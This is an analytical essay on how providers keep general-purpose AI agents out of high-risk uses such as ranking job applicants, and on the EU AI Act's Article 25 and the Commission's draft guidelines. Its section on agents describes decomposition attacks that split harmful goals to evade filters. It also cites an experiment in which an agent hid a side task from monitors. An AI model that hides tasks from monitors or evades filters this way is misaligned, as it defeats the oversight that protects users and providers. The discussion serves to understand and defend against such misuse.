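# Keeping a general-purpose AI agent out of high-risk uses by settings and contract

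## What it means to restrict an agent by settings and contract

A general-purpose AI agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a web browser or a terminal to carry out many kinds of multi-step task. A language model proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. The provider is the company, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, that builds the model or agent and supplies it to others. The customer, which EU law calls the "deployer", is the person or organisation that uses the agent, such as a bank or a software firm that builds it into its own product.

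A single general-purpose AI agent can book travel, repair a database and sort job applications. High-risk uses are those that a law or company policy singles out for extra duties, and the list differs between laws and policies. A provider can block these uses for all customers, or allow them only for some, in two ways. The first is a model-level restriction, in which the provider trains the model without the ability, trains the ability out, or withholds the model altogether. The second is a configuration gate, which restricts the account or deployment and leaves the model's weights (the numbers, fixed by training, that determine what it can do) unchanged.

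EU law makes nearly the same distinction. The European Commission explains in its published answers on the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system, and the Act has no separate category for agents. Technical gates are mostly parts of the system, while a model-level restriction carries over to every system built on the model.

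The clearest example of a configuration gate is from June 2026, when Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies with some of those safeguards lifted. The two names still covered one model in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). When a safeguard stopped a request to Fable 5, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete such requests. The arrangement therefore relied on the weaker model's limited ability as well as on the gate.

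Removing an ability from the model takes it away from a hospital's security team as well as from someone trying to break in. A gate outside the model can treat the two differently, and the provider can change it in an afternoon, but it works only as well as the provider's information about who is asking and why. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI safety is not a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket rules in either direction are unhelpful. That seems right, but it leaves open which uses a gate can effectively block.

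### The path of one request

Suppose a firm sells recruitment software. It rents an agent from a provider and connects the agent to its software through an API, the interface by which one program sends requests to another. The firm has told the provider that the agent will schedule interviews, but a recruiter at one of the firm's clients asks it to read forty applications and name the five people worth interviewing. The provider could stop this at seven points, some of them long before the recruiter makes the request.

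When the firm signed up, the provider learnt a name, an email address and a payment card, and perhaps asked for proof of identity or company papers. All of this concerns who is paying. The recruiter has no account with the provider, which may not know the recruiter exists. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that customers attach an identifier to each of their end users, so that it can block one person instead of a whole organisation.

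The second point is the contract, where the provider can set preconditions that a customer must promise, prove or put in place before a use is allowed, and can ask the customer to declare a purpose. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs, including customers who come through cloud companies and resellers, and the end users of products that other firms build on Claude. The rules therefore formally apply to the recruiter, but the provider has only the firm's statement about future use, made before anyone had asked the agent to do anything.

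The provider may then check the region by comparing a billing address, or the connection's network address, with a list of countries it serves. This shows where the request appears to come from, but a relay in another country hides the person's location, and nothing at this stage shows where the answer goes next.

A feature flag is a setting that turns a function or a safeguard on or off for a given account, group or region. The provider might leave file reading off for the recruitment firm, and the request would then fail at once. But the flag depends only on the account, so if the firm needs file reading to find interviewers' calendars, the agent can read the applications too.

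Tool permissions give finer control. They determine whether the agent may read files, send email or run commands, and whether a person must approve first. The provider can see each action, such as which file the agent opens or which command it runs, but not what the action is for. When the tools belong to the customer, the provider often cannot see the action's effect either.

The sixth point is the safeguard classifier, a separate program that reads requests and outputs and blocks or reroutes those it judges dangerous. It is the only automatic check on the list that deals with content. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's classifiers to be cautious, accepting that they would catch some harmless requests, and said they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also conceded that probably nobody can rule out every universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on any topic, and aimed instead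 to make such tricks slow and costly. A classifier could be trained to recognise the ranking of applicants, but it could not determine from the text whether a manager will read the forty applications herself afterwards or simply invite the five.

The last control is account review, which happens after the model has answered. OpenAI sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high thresholds gets an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, it loses access to the model. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that operate across many requests. Reviewers can use such records to find patterns that no single request shows, but they see only what passed through the provider's machines, and the interviews may be over by the time they review it.

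The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts safeguards in a similar way. Access safeguards keep bad actors off the system, system safeguards stop people who already have access from getting harmful behaviour out of it, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. A contract does not fit neatly into any of these categories. The institute advises rewriting usage-policy sentences of the form "users are not allowed to" as "safeguards must prevent users from", and then collecting evidence that the rewritten sentences are true. A provider can at least attempt this for cyberattacks, but for the recruiter's request it is hard to say what the evidence would be.

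### Ranking CVs and writing an exploit

Lists of high-risk uses include two different kinds of use. A context-defined use is risky because of who is affected and what is decided, though the skill involved is ordinary. Ranking CVs, for example, takes reading and comparing, and a provider could not sell an agent without those skills. The Anthropic policy lists screening, ranking, advancing and rejecting job candidates among its high-risk uses, but it exempts internal summaries that are not the final recommendation. Forty summaries with the strongest candidate at the top could be high-risk or exempt, depending on what the recruiter does with them.

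A capability-defined use is risky because the skill itself is dangerous. An exploit, for example, is code that uses a flaw in software to make it do something its owner never intended, such as giving an attacker control of the machine. Few people can write a working exploit against a well-defended system, so an agent that can do it gives many others an ability they lacked. A provider can reasonably consider leaving this skill out of the model. Exploit code also tends to be recognizable, so a classifier can look for it.

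Whether a use is allowed still depends on context. The Anthropic policy forbids users to discover or exploit vulnerabilities without the authorisation of the system's owner, but they may do the same work on their own systems, with permission, or under a bug bounty, a scheme in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. The code can be identical in all these cases. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that most requests lie in a grey zone, where the same output is harmful or harmless depending on who requested it and for what purpose, and proposes access controls as the remedy. Verified-access programmes are based on that idea and relax safeguards for accounts whose holders have proved who they are and what they do.

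Providers rely on different checks for different uses. For exploits, a provider can block requests by content, then use the customer's identity to decide whom to exempt. For CVs, it can learn little from the content and not much more from the customer's identity, since respectable companies are the sort of customer that ranks applicants. It therefore relies mostly on the customer's promise not to use the agent for ranking them.

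### Why an agent is harder to gate than a chatbot

With a chatbot, the question and answer pass through the provider's systems as text, and a person then has to act on the answer. An agent takes the actions itself. A task may run to hundreds of steps, and the steps of a harmful task can look like those of a legitimate one. For example, an agent might be asked to list the machines on a network, find out which version of the software each one runs, check whether that version has known flaws, and write a small test for one of those flaws. A system administrator could ask for any of these steps as part of routine work.

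Researchers call it a decomposition attack when an attacker deliberately splits a harmful goal into pieces that would each pass a filter. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier test set, DecomposedHarm, in which Chen and colleagues turned harmful agent tasks into series of seemingly innocent sub-tasks and had people check them. Mixing in random harmless sub-tasks made the harmful goal harder to recognise. Showing the monitor the whole history may not be enough. In an experiment the benchmark paper cites, an agent spread a hidden side task over several proposed code changes, and monitors that were only given more history missed it. A monitor that tracked how suspicion built up from one change to the next caught it. The agent hid the task in that experiment, not a customer, but the difficulty for the monitor is much the same.

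A provider can't set the filter to stop anything doubtful, because nearly all traffic is harmless and a company can stop or escalate only a small part of it. The benchmark paper therefore uses the share of attacks caught at a chosen rate of false alarms as a key measure. As a hypothetical example, if one task in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 90% of harmful tasks while wrongly stopping 1% of harmless ones, then out of a million tasks it catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and stops 9,999 harmless ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If the provider loosens the filter to anger fewer customers, more harmful tasks get through.

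Tools make it harder for the provider to tell what an agent is being used for, because many of them are the customer's own. The provider can see, for example, that the agent called a function named "update record" with certain values, but software on the customer's servers determines whether that call changes a delivery address or dismisses a warehouse worker. Anthropic deals with this by making users responsible for what their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. A customer can also split a job between two providers' agents, and then neither provider has the full record to review.

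Eric Rescorla, a computer security specialist, concludes in a July 2026 policy paper that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is not practical (Rescorla, 2026). But plenty of unwelcome use comes from less sophisticated people, who would not recognize a decomposition attack, and a modest obstacle may well deter them.

### The two ways a gate fails

The recruitment firm told the truth when it signed up and said it wanted the agent to schedule interviews. Months later, someone found that the agent could also rank applicants, and the firm began using it for that without thinking to tell the provider. This is repurposing, the use of an agent for something other than the purpose declared or allowed, in this case by an honest customer. A stricter identity check would not have prevented it, because the firm had not lied about who it was.

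The other failure is that someone the provider did not approve gets in under a false or borrowed identity. The Anthropic policy forbids several ways of doing this: opening a new account after a ban, lending an account to someone who is banned, paying with stolen cards, and reselling access through services that route requests through consumer subscriptions. Identity checks do help here, unless the attacker has convincing identity documents or a real customer's password.

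A provider that confuses the two problems will choose the wrong remedy. Better checks at sign-up don't prevent repurposing. Closer monitoring of account activity helps with both problems, but it reduces privacy and usually detects misuse only after it has happened.

### GPT-3 reviews and "structured access"

Providers have used access controls to restrict their models before. In June 2020 OpenAI began to offer its language model GPT-3 through an API and kept the model on its own servers. One reason it gave was that it could respond to misuse more easily this way than if it published the model, because nobody could adjust access after publication. Every application had to pass a production review before it went live. Reviewers asked how open-ended the application was, how risky it was, who its end users were and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. They worried most about open-ended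 applications, because spammers could also use a tool that produces large amounts of text on any prompt.

OpenAI's review relied on evidence from the applicant. The form asked for the primary use case, the kinds of user, the safety measures and a video of no more than two minutes per feature, including at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. A reviewer could judge from this whether the plan was sensible, but not whether the developer would keep to it.

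In November 2021, OpenAI dropped the waiting list for its API but kept reviewing applications before launch (OpenAI, 2021). The following March, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, many in ways it had not foreseen or had not expected to be so common. It had prepared for political disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and people acting out racist fantasies. One of its settings, a cap on output length, had little effect on violations in a pilot study. These cases suggest that people who write the questions on an application form will miss many of the uses people later think of, although the count does not measure how often the review failed, since developers could experiment with the model before any review.

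The review ended in March 2023. In *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*, TechCrunch reports a spokesperson's explanation that OpenAI had approved the overwhelming majority of apps, and that its monitoring had improved so much over the previous year that it could detect problems after the fact instead of vetting apps in advance. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* also attributes the change to better automated monitoring. TechCrunch added a commercial reason, which was that OpenAI was under pressure to turn a profit and could take on customers faster without a queue. The high approval rate could equally mean that nearly all applicants were harmless or that the form did not separate harmful applicants from harmless ones.

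By then the general approach was known as structured access. Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) describes developers who allow controlled, arm's length interactions with their AI systems instead of handing the systems out. The aim is to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading widely while still letting people use the safe ones. In Shevlane's account, the developer restricts how people use the system and also stops them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. All seven checkpoints depend on preventing such workarounds, because a customer with its own copy of the weights can run the model without a classifier, flags or account review.

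### Prevent, detect or assign blame

In 2023 OpenAI moved its effort from stopping bad applications to finding them, which suggests testing whether a gate prevents a use, detects it, or only assigns blame for it. A gate prevents a use if the use cannot go ahead unless someone defeats the gate. It detects a use if the provider learns of it afterwards, in time to act. If it does neither, the use goes ahead, the provider may never hear of it, and the gate only establishes who is responsible for the harm. Blame can still deter some users, since a listed company with a legal department and a regulator has reasons to keep its word that a thief using someone else's password does not.

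| Checkpoint | Honest account, repurposed | False or borrowed identity |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up and identity check | No effect | Prevents, if the check is good enough |
| Contract | Assigns blame | Assigns blame, perhaps to a name that leads nowhere |
| Region | No effect within a permitted country | Prevents, unless the traffic goes through a relay or reseller |
| Feature flag | Prevents only what needs the missing function | The same, unless the borrowed account has the function |
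| Tool permissions | Prevents forbidden actions, not forbidden purposes | The same |
| Safeguard classifier | Can prevent capability-defined uses; weak on context-defined ones | The same, unless the borrowed account has an exemption |
| Account review | Detects later, if a pattern shows | Detects later; the person may return under another name |

Only the entries in the middle column apply to the recruiter's request. Unless file reading is off or someone has trained a classifier to detect hiring requests, the agent returns the five names within minutes, and the provider is left with a contract clause that the firm has broken.

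## The EU AI Act: when a provider may say that high-risk uses are excluded

The contract clause that the recruitment firm broke may determine who has to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act places most of its duties on the provider of a high-risk AI system, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on what its provider says it is for. A provider that rules out ranking job applicants may avoid those duties, which may then fall on a customer that ranks applicants anyway.

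According to the European Commission's published answers, the provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Before selling the system, it must assess whether the system conforms to the Act, sign a declaration, attach the CE mark and register the system in an EU database. It must also keep the documentation for ten years. No authority has enforced these rules yet, because the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment.

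### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is based on product safety and covers AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices, when the product needs an outside assessment. The second is based on use and matters more for an office agent. Annex III of the Act lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential public and private services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Software for one of these areas is high-risk only if it matches a listed use.

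The employment entry covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. It also covers systems for deciding on promotion and dismissal and for monitoring workers' performance. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as its example.

Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. The definition covers the provider's intentions, not the customer's, and the evidence for them is what the provider has written in its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation.

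Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from reasonably expected human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) point out that such misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, therefore notes that a misuse does not become part of the intended purpose just because it is foreseeable.

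Article 9 requires providers to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse, but only for systems that are already high-risk. If an agent is outside the high-risk category, its provider has no such duty under these rules, even if it could easily predict that customers will use the agent to rank applicants.

### Scheduling interviews and ranking applicants

Under Article 6(3), a system whose use is on the list is not high-risk if it does not materially influence a decision. A system can qualify for this exception if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares for an assessment that a person then carries out. The exception never covers profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics, such as likely performance at work.

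*EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, explains how the Commission would apply this to hiring. Tools that analyse, filter, score or rank candidates will typically be high-risk. Tools that put CV data into a standard format, detect duplicates or schedule interviews may not be, provided they do not affect the substance of the decision. The recruitment firm's declared use and its actual use therefore fall into different legal categories, although the same agent reads the same files for both.

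Having a human recruiter make the final choice does not automatically take a system out of the high-risk category. Dividing the job among several tools does not either, because the Commission would look at whether the combination shapes the outcome. WSGR Data Advisor gives the example of AI agents that supply data to a decision-making system, which the draft treats together as a single system. In principle, this also covers a customer who splits a job between two providers' agents.

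### Article 25, step by step

A company that uses someone else's AI system is normally a deployer, with lighter duties than the provider. Article 25 sets out when it becomes a provider itself, and the website page *Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain* reproduces the article as amended in 2026. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one that stays high-risk. It also takes them on under Article 25(1)(c) if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, in a way that makes the system high-risk.

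Under Article 25(2), the first provider then no longer counts as the provider of that specific system. It must still help the new provider by supplying information, technical access and other assistance, unless it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 law that amended the Act, made such an exclusion more valuable. It requires the help to include, where relevant, technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. It also makes breaches of this duty punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Under the amended text, a clear exclusion ends both the duty to cooperate and the duty to hand over documentation, whereas the 2024 wording mentioned only the documentation.

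The drafting leaves two problems. Under the exemption, "this paragraph" does not apply when the provider has excluded high-risk uses, but the paragraph includes the sentence that releases the first provider from its role. On a literal reading, a provider that excluded high-risk uses would lose the release along with the duty to help. The legislators can hardly have meant this, since the rest of the sentence is only about cooperation and documentation. The second problem is harder to resolve. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and any supplier of an AI system or model used in it to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. It has no exemption for suppliers that have excluded high-risk uses.

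### An office agent that ranks job applicants

Suppose that in 2028 an insurance company rents a general-purpose agent for office work. The provider's website, instructions and contract each say that the agent is for email, calendars and spreadsheets, and exclude its use for evaluating job applicants. The insurer's HR department receives 300 applications for a vacancy and asks the agent to score them and list the best 20.

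Annex III lists evaluating job candidates as a high-risk use. The exception in Article 6(3) does not apply, because the list of candidates materially influences who gets an interview, and scoring people on their suitability for a job is profiling. The agent was not high-risk when the provider sold it, because every document excluded recruitment. If the insurer has changed the agent's intended purpose, Article 25(1)(c) makes the insurer the provider of a high-risk system.

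The insurer should then have done the work required of a provider before the agent read the first application. It would have to assess the system itself, but would not need an outside assessor, because within Annex III only biometric systems can require one. To do that, it would need to know how the original provider developed and tested the agent and where the agent tends to fail. The original provider has most of this information but can refuse to share it under Article 25(2) because it excluded the use. The insurer's realistic options are to stop using the agent for this purpose or to buy a product whose provider has accepted the duties.

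An insurer with a careful legal department therefore has a good reason to keep the agent away from job applications. But the personnel manager who typed the request may never have read the instructions, and the agent still returns the 20 names. Article 25 assigns blame, but it prevents the use only if someone at the insurer knows the rule and acts on it.

It is also unclear whether typing a request changes the intended purpose. According to DLA Piper, the user of a multi-purpose system defines its purpose in the regulatory sense and may therefore acquire the provider's duties. But Article 3(12) refers to the provider's intention and documents, and the insurer has written no documents. One could argue that the insurer has only misused an office agent, in which case the agent never became high-risk and nobody has the high-risk duties towards the 300 applicants. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for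 revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance* reports that the advocacy group CDT Europe has asked the Commission to specify in the guidance when deployers take on providers' responsibilities after modifying the intended purpose.

The recruitment software firm's position is more complicated than the insurer's because it sells its own product with the agent inside. If it sells that product under its own name, it is probably the provider of that system, and its sales materials and instructions help determine whether the product is high-risk. If it offers only interview scheduling and rules out ranking, the client whose recruiter uses the product to rank applicants could become the next provider. The same questions about exclusion and purpose then come up between the firm and its client.

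### Paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft

All of this assumes that the agent was not high-risk when the provider sold it. The Commission's draft guidelines, published for consultation on 19 May 2026, would make that harder to establish. Paragraph 12 covers multi-purpose and general-purpose systems. If a provider presents its system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, and the system would be high-risk from the start. This applies especially where the uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" given what the system can do.

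The relevant documents include the usage policy, terms of service, contract, instructions and advertising. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning effectively promote the excluded use. The European Commission wants any limits to be "clearly, concretely, and coherently described across all materials".

Suppose the insurer's provider had advertised its agent as an assistant for any task, with a customer story about faster hiring, and had excluded recruitment only in its terms of service. Under paragraph 12, the agent would be high-risk when the provider sold it. Article 25(1)(c) covers only systems that were not already high-risk, so the insurer would remain a deployer and the provider would keep its duties. Which company has these duties would therefore depend on how the provider marketed the agent. The table assumes that the insurer's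 request counts as a change of purpose.

| How the provider presents the agent | Status when sold | Once the insurer ranks applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Office work only; every document rules out high-risk uses | Not high-risk | The insurer has the provider's duties, and the first provider need not help under Article 25(2) |
| A narrow task such as managing calendars; no mention of high-risk uses | Not high-risk | The insurer has the provider's duties, and the first provider must help |
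| Any task, including hiring; only the terms of service rule out recruitment | High-risk under paragraph 12 | The first provider keeps its duties, and the insurer has a deployer's duties |

DLA Piper describes paragraph 12 as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and thinks it may be hard to overcome. Many providers advertise their products for human resources, recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions, all of which overlap with Annex III. A policy like Anthropic's, which allows high-risk uses on certain conditions, does not exclude them either. The conditions may make those uses safer, but under paragraph 12 they would seem to confirm that the provider intends such uses.

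### The dispute over general-purpose systems

Before the draft appeared, BSA, a trade association for software companies, warned the Commission against treating all flexible or multi-use AI as inherently high-risk. In July 2026, BSA (2026) called for clearer guidance on how to classify general-purpose AI. Its recommendations on the draft go further, asking the Commission to remove the sentence about feasible and reasonably foreseeable uses and arguing that classification should depend on a system's intended purpose rather than on how other companies reconfigure or integrate it.

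A broader version of the objection is that paragraph 12 covers nearly every general-purpose system, because people can use such a system for almost anything. Abel Dantas, in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, reports that the large model providers have made this argument in the consultation and in public. Dantas represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the AI Act Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission.

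Dantas replies that the argument misreads paragraph 12, which covers a capable system only if its provider presents it as able to do anything and does not genuinely limit or exclude the high-risk uses. A provider can comply with the rules for the high-risk parts, treat the whole system as high-risk, or build a version that actually excludes those uses. It can't sell an unrestricted agent for every purpose without meeting the obligations.

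Dantas seems to have the stronger argument about the wording. Although "reasonably foreseeable" resembles the wording of Article 3(13), where foreseeable misuse is by definition not an intended purpose, a use can be misuse only if it departs from the purpose the provider has set. When a provider advertises its agent for any office task, a customer who ranks applicants with it is using it as advertised. The sentence BSA wants to remove becomes a problem mainly if an authority applies it to a provider that has set consistent limits, and the draft does not support that reading.

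Dantas's claim that providers can easily impose real limits is less convincing. He points out that ChatGPT refuses to give instructions for bombs and biological weapons, although its training data contained enough information to produce them. A model can often recognise such a request from its content, but a request to rank CVs could come from a recruiter or from a teacher preparing a class on job applications. A provider could train its agent to decline when a user plainly asks it to choose between real applicants, which would stop some honest customers. That training would be much less reliable against a request to "summarise these files, most relevant first".

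### An exclusion that works, or one with consistent wording

One provider might write in every document that customers may not use its agent to evaluate job applicants, even though the agent ranks applicants for anyone who asks. Another might advertise its agent for all office work but run a classifier that stops nine out of ten attempts to rank applicants. Under the draft's wording, the first agent is not high-risk and the second probably is, although the second provider prevents far more ranking. The second provider could take its agent out of the high-risk category by editing its website and instructions, without changing the classifier.

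Paragraph 12 of the draft therefore mostly tests whether the provider's documents are consistent. Dantas may want a limit that works in practice, but the paragraph requires no evidence that the exclusion stops anyone. It also does not address a provider whose own records show customers ignoring the limit every day. This follows from Article 3(12), which defines purpose by the provider's documents, and guidelines cannot change that definition.

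Keeping marketing consistent with the exclusion still has some practical value. A provider that excludes recruitment has to give up its hiring templates, its customer stories about faster shortlisting and its sales pitches to HR departments. Some customers will then never think of using the agent for hiring, and others will read the limit and respect it. The exclusion has little effect on a customer who wants job candidates ranked and doesn't care about the instructions.

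An earlier version of the Act came closer to a test of results. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted a negotiating position with special rules for general-purpose AI systems. Systems that might be put to high-risk uses would have had to meet high-risk requirements, which the Commission would adapt for such systems. A provider could avoid this by explicitly excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions or accompanying information. But it had to do so in good faith, and the exclusion did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. A provider that learnt of misuse also had to take necessary and proportionate measures against it.

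These rules were dropped during the negotiations with the Parliament. The good-faith condition might have been unworkable. Any provider of a general-purpose agent has reason to expect some misuse, so a strict authority could have rejected almost every exclusion. The duty to respond to known misuse was more practical, but neither Article 25(2) nor paragraph 12 has an equivalent. A provider can therefore rely on its exclusion without checking whether customers follow it.

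The July 2026 regulation contains an example of a stricter test. It bans AI systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. A provider that never intended its system to create such material still breaks the law if the system's design makes it a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification, and if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it. The test covers foreseeable misuse, and the provider must correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

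According to the regulation's introduction, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Training the model to refuse, filtering its output, restricting its use and detecting abuse can all contribute. A line in the terms of service would not be enough by itself. The legal test here is whether a gate works, and a company could meet it by combining model-level restrictions with configuration gates.

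One reason to treat the two cases differently is that a filter can look for nudity in an image, whereas a ranked list of names may look like any other list. A duty to reliably prevent ranking might force providers to block a great deal of harmless office work. For high-risk uses, the legislators could still have imposed a weaker duty, such as looking for obvious recruitment use and acting on it, but they did not.

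### What is in force, and what is still a draft

The Commission appears not to have adopted the final classification guidelines by late November 2026. It extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, reports that the Commission intended to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, covers recent Commission work in detail, including a draft template for assessing effects on fundamental rights, but reports no final guidelines as of 24 November. No revised paragraph 12 seems to have appeared, so the May wording remains the best guide to the Commission's view.

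The Commission is also preparing guidelines on Article 25, which could settle whether the insurer's typed request changes the intended purpose. Its *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* includes them in the plans for 2026, but no draft appears to have been published yet. Neither set of guidelines will be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. In the meantime, each provider classifies its own system, and the authorities can challenge the classification.

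Which authority does so may depend on who built the agent. Under the July 2026 regulation, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities continue to supervise other deployers. In the insurer's case, the AI Office might have to decide whether the provider's exclusion was consistent, while a national authority decided whether the insurer had changed the purpose.

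The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 moved that date to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The legislators blamed delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest.

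The rules will apply to a high-risk system sold before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. This exemption may not cover agents for long, since providers update them often, but it is unclear which updates count as significant design changes.

The EU has postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 25. A company that uses an office agent to rank job applicants in December 2026 therefore doesn't yet become a provider of a high-risk system, regardless of what the agent's instructions exclude. It must still obey data protection and employment discrimination law, which apply to the ranking whatever purpose the provider sold the agent for.

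## Usage policies: conditions customers must meet for high-risk uses

An insurer that ranks job applicants in December 2026 does not yet have duties under the AI Act's high-risk rules, but its contract with the provider may already impose some. Large providers publish usage policies, which customers accept as part of the terms of service. These policies set out what customers may not do and what they must do before certain uses.

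Anthropic's current usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026. It bans some uses for everyone, such as developing weapons, and allows others only for customers who meet certain conditions. These conditions apply when a customer uses Claude to provide a recommendation in any of eleven areas.

| Area | Recommendations that count |
|---|---|
| Legal | Advising a person on their rights or a specific legal matter; preparing documents for them to sign or file |
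| Medical | Diagnosing; starting, stopping or adjusting treatment; interpreting a person's symptoms or test results |
| Finance | Recommending specific investments to a person; advising on their taxes or preparing a return |
| Credit | Approving, refusing or changing a loan; producing credit scores for such decisions |
| Insurance | Underwriting and pricing policies; deciding claims and coverage; cancelling policies |
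| Housing | Approving, refusing or ranking applications to rent or buy; starting evictions |
| Employment | Screening, ranking or rejecting candidates; hiring and promotion; setting hours and pay; evaluating and disciplining workers |
| Education and credentials | Admissions; grading decisive exams; granting professional licences; misconduct findings |
| Healthcare access | Triage and waiting lists; eligibility for treatment or care |
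| Public benefits and services | Eligibility for benefits, their amount and their suspension |
| Legal status and adjudication | Outcomes of civil, administrative or arbitral cases; immigration, asylum and citizenship |

Legal, medical and financial recommendations are mostly advice to a person. The other eight areas mostly concern decisions an organisation makes about a person, who may never see what Claude wrote. The table omits criminal justice decisions because the policy bans them outright.

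### Human review and disclosure

The policy requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" each recommendation before the customer passes it on as advice or uses it to carry out a decision. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation, the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence if the law requires one for the activity. The reviewer remains responsible for the result. The customer must also clearly tell whoever receives the advice or is the subject of the decision that AI helped produce it.

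Under these conditions, the recruiter with forty applications must review the ranking before she invites anyone, and all forty applicants must be told that AI was involved, including the 35 she rejects. But the policy does not specify how much she has to read. If she reads only the top five applications, she may notice a weak one among them, but she will miss a strong candidate ranked 23rd. A meaningful review seems to require reading at least some of the applications near the bottom.

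The policy also doesn't specify which company must meet each condition. It requires "users" to meet them, and the recruitment software firm, its client and the recruiter are all users. The firm could assume that its client informs the applicants, while the client assumes that the software does.

Customers may use Claude without meeting these conditions to give general information, to explain or carry out a decision that a qualified person has already made, or to apply a fixed rule without exercising judgement about the individual. For example, an agent may reject every applicant without a driving licence, but the conditions apply if it rejects applicants who seem unsuited to driving work. The distinction makes sense because a person chose the fixed rule and can answer for it. But the exemption gives customers a reason to describe a judgement as a rule, and the provider would have to examine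 the instructions closely to tell the difference.

Another exception covers some decisions that wholly favour the individual. Where the law permits, a customer may skip human review when it pays an insurance claim, approves coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, grants eligibility for a healthcare service, or grants or continues a public benefit. Partial or conditional approvals do not qualify. A claimant who is paid in full has little reason to want a human to check the decision first, and the exception lets reviewers spend their time on refusals.

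Hiring is not among these exceptions, presumably because interviewing one applicant usually means not interviewing another. The exceptions do cover healthcare programmes with a fixed number of places, where approving one person can also mean turning away another. An unreviewed approval may therefore harm the next person on the waiting list, even though Claude made no recommendation about that person.

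### The same ranking under three versions of the policy

Anthropic's usage policy has treated the recruiter's ranking differently at different times. The June 2024 policy named CV screening as a high-risk use and required a qualified professional to review decisions about an individual. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), published that August, explained that the requirements applied only when the model's outputs were consumer-facing, not to interactions between businesses. The updated policy took effect in September 2025.

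The recruitment software firm sells to other businesses, and the applicants never see the ranking. The firm could therefore have argued that its clients needed no reviewer, although the same announcement listed employment among the areas the requirements were meant for. The November 2026 policy rules out this argument because its conditions apply to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation, and they protect the person a decision is about as well as the person who reads the output.

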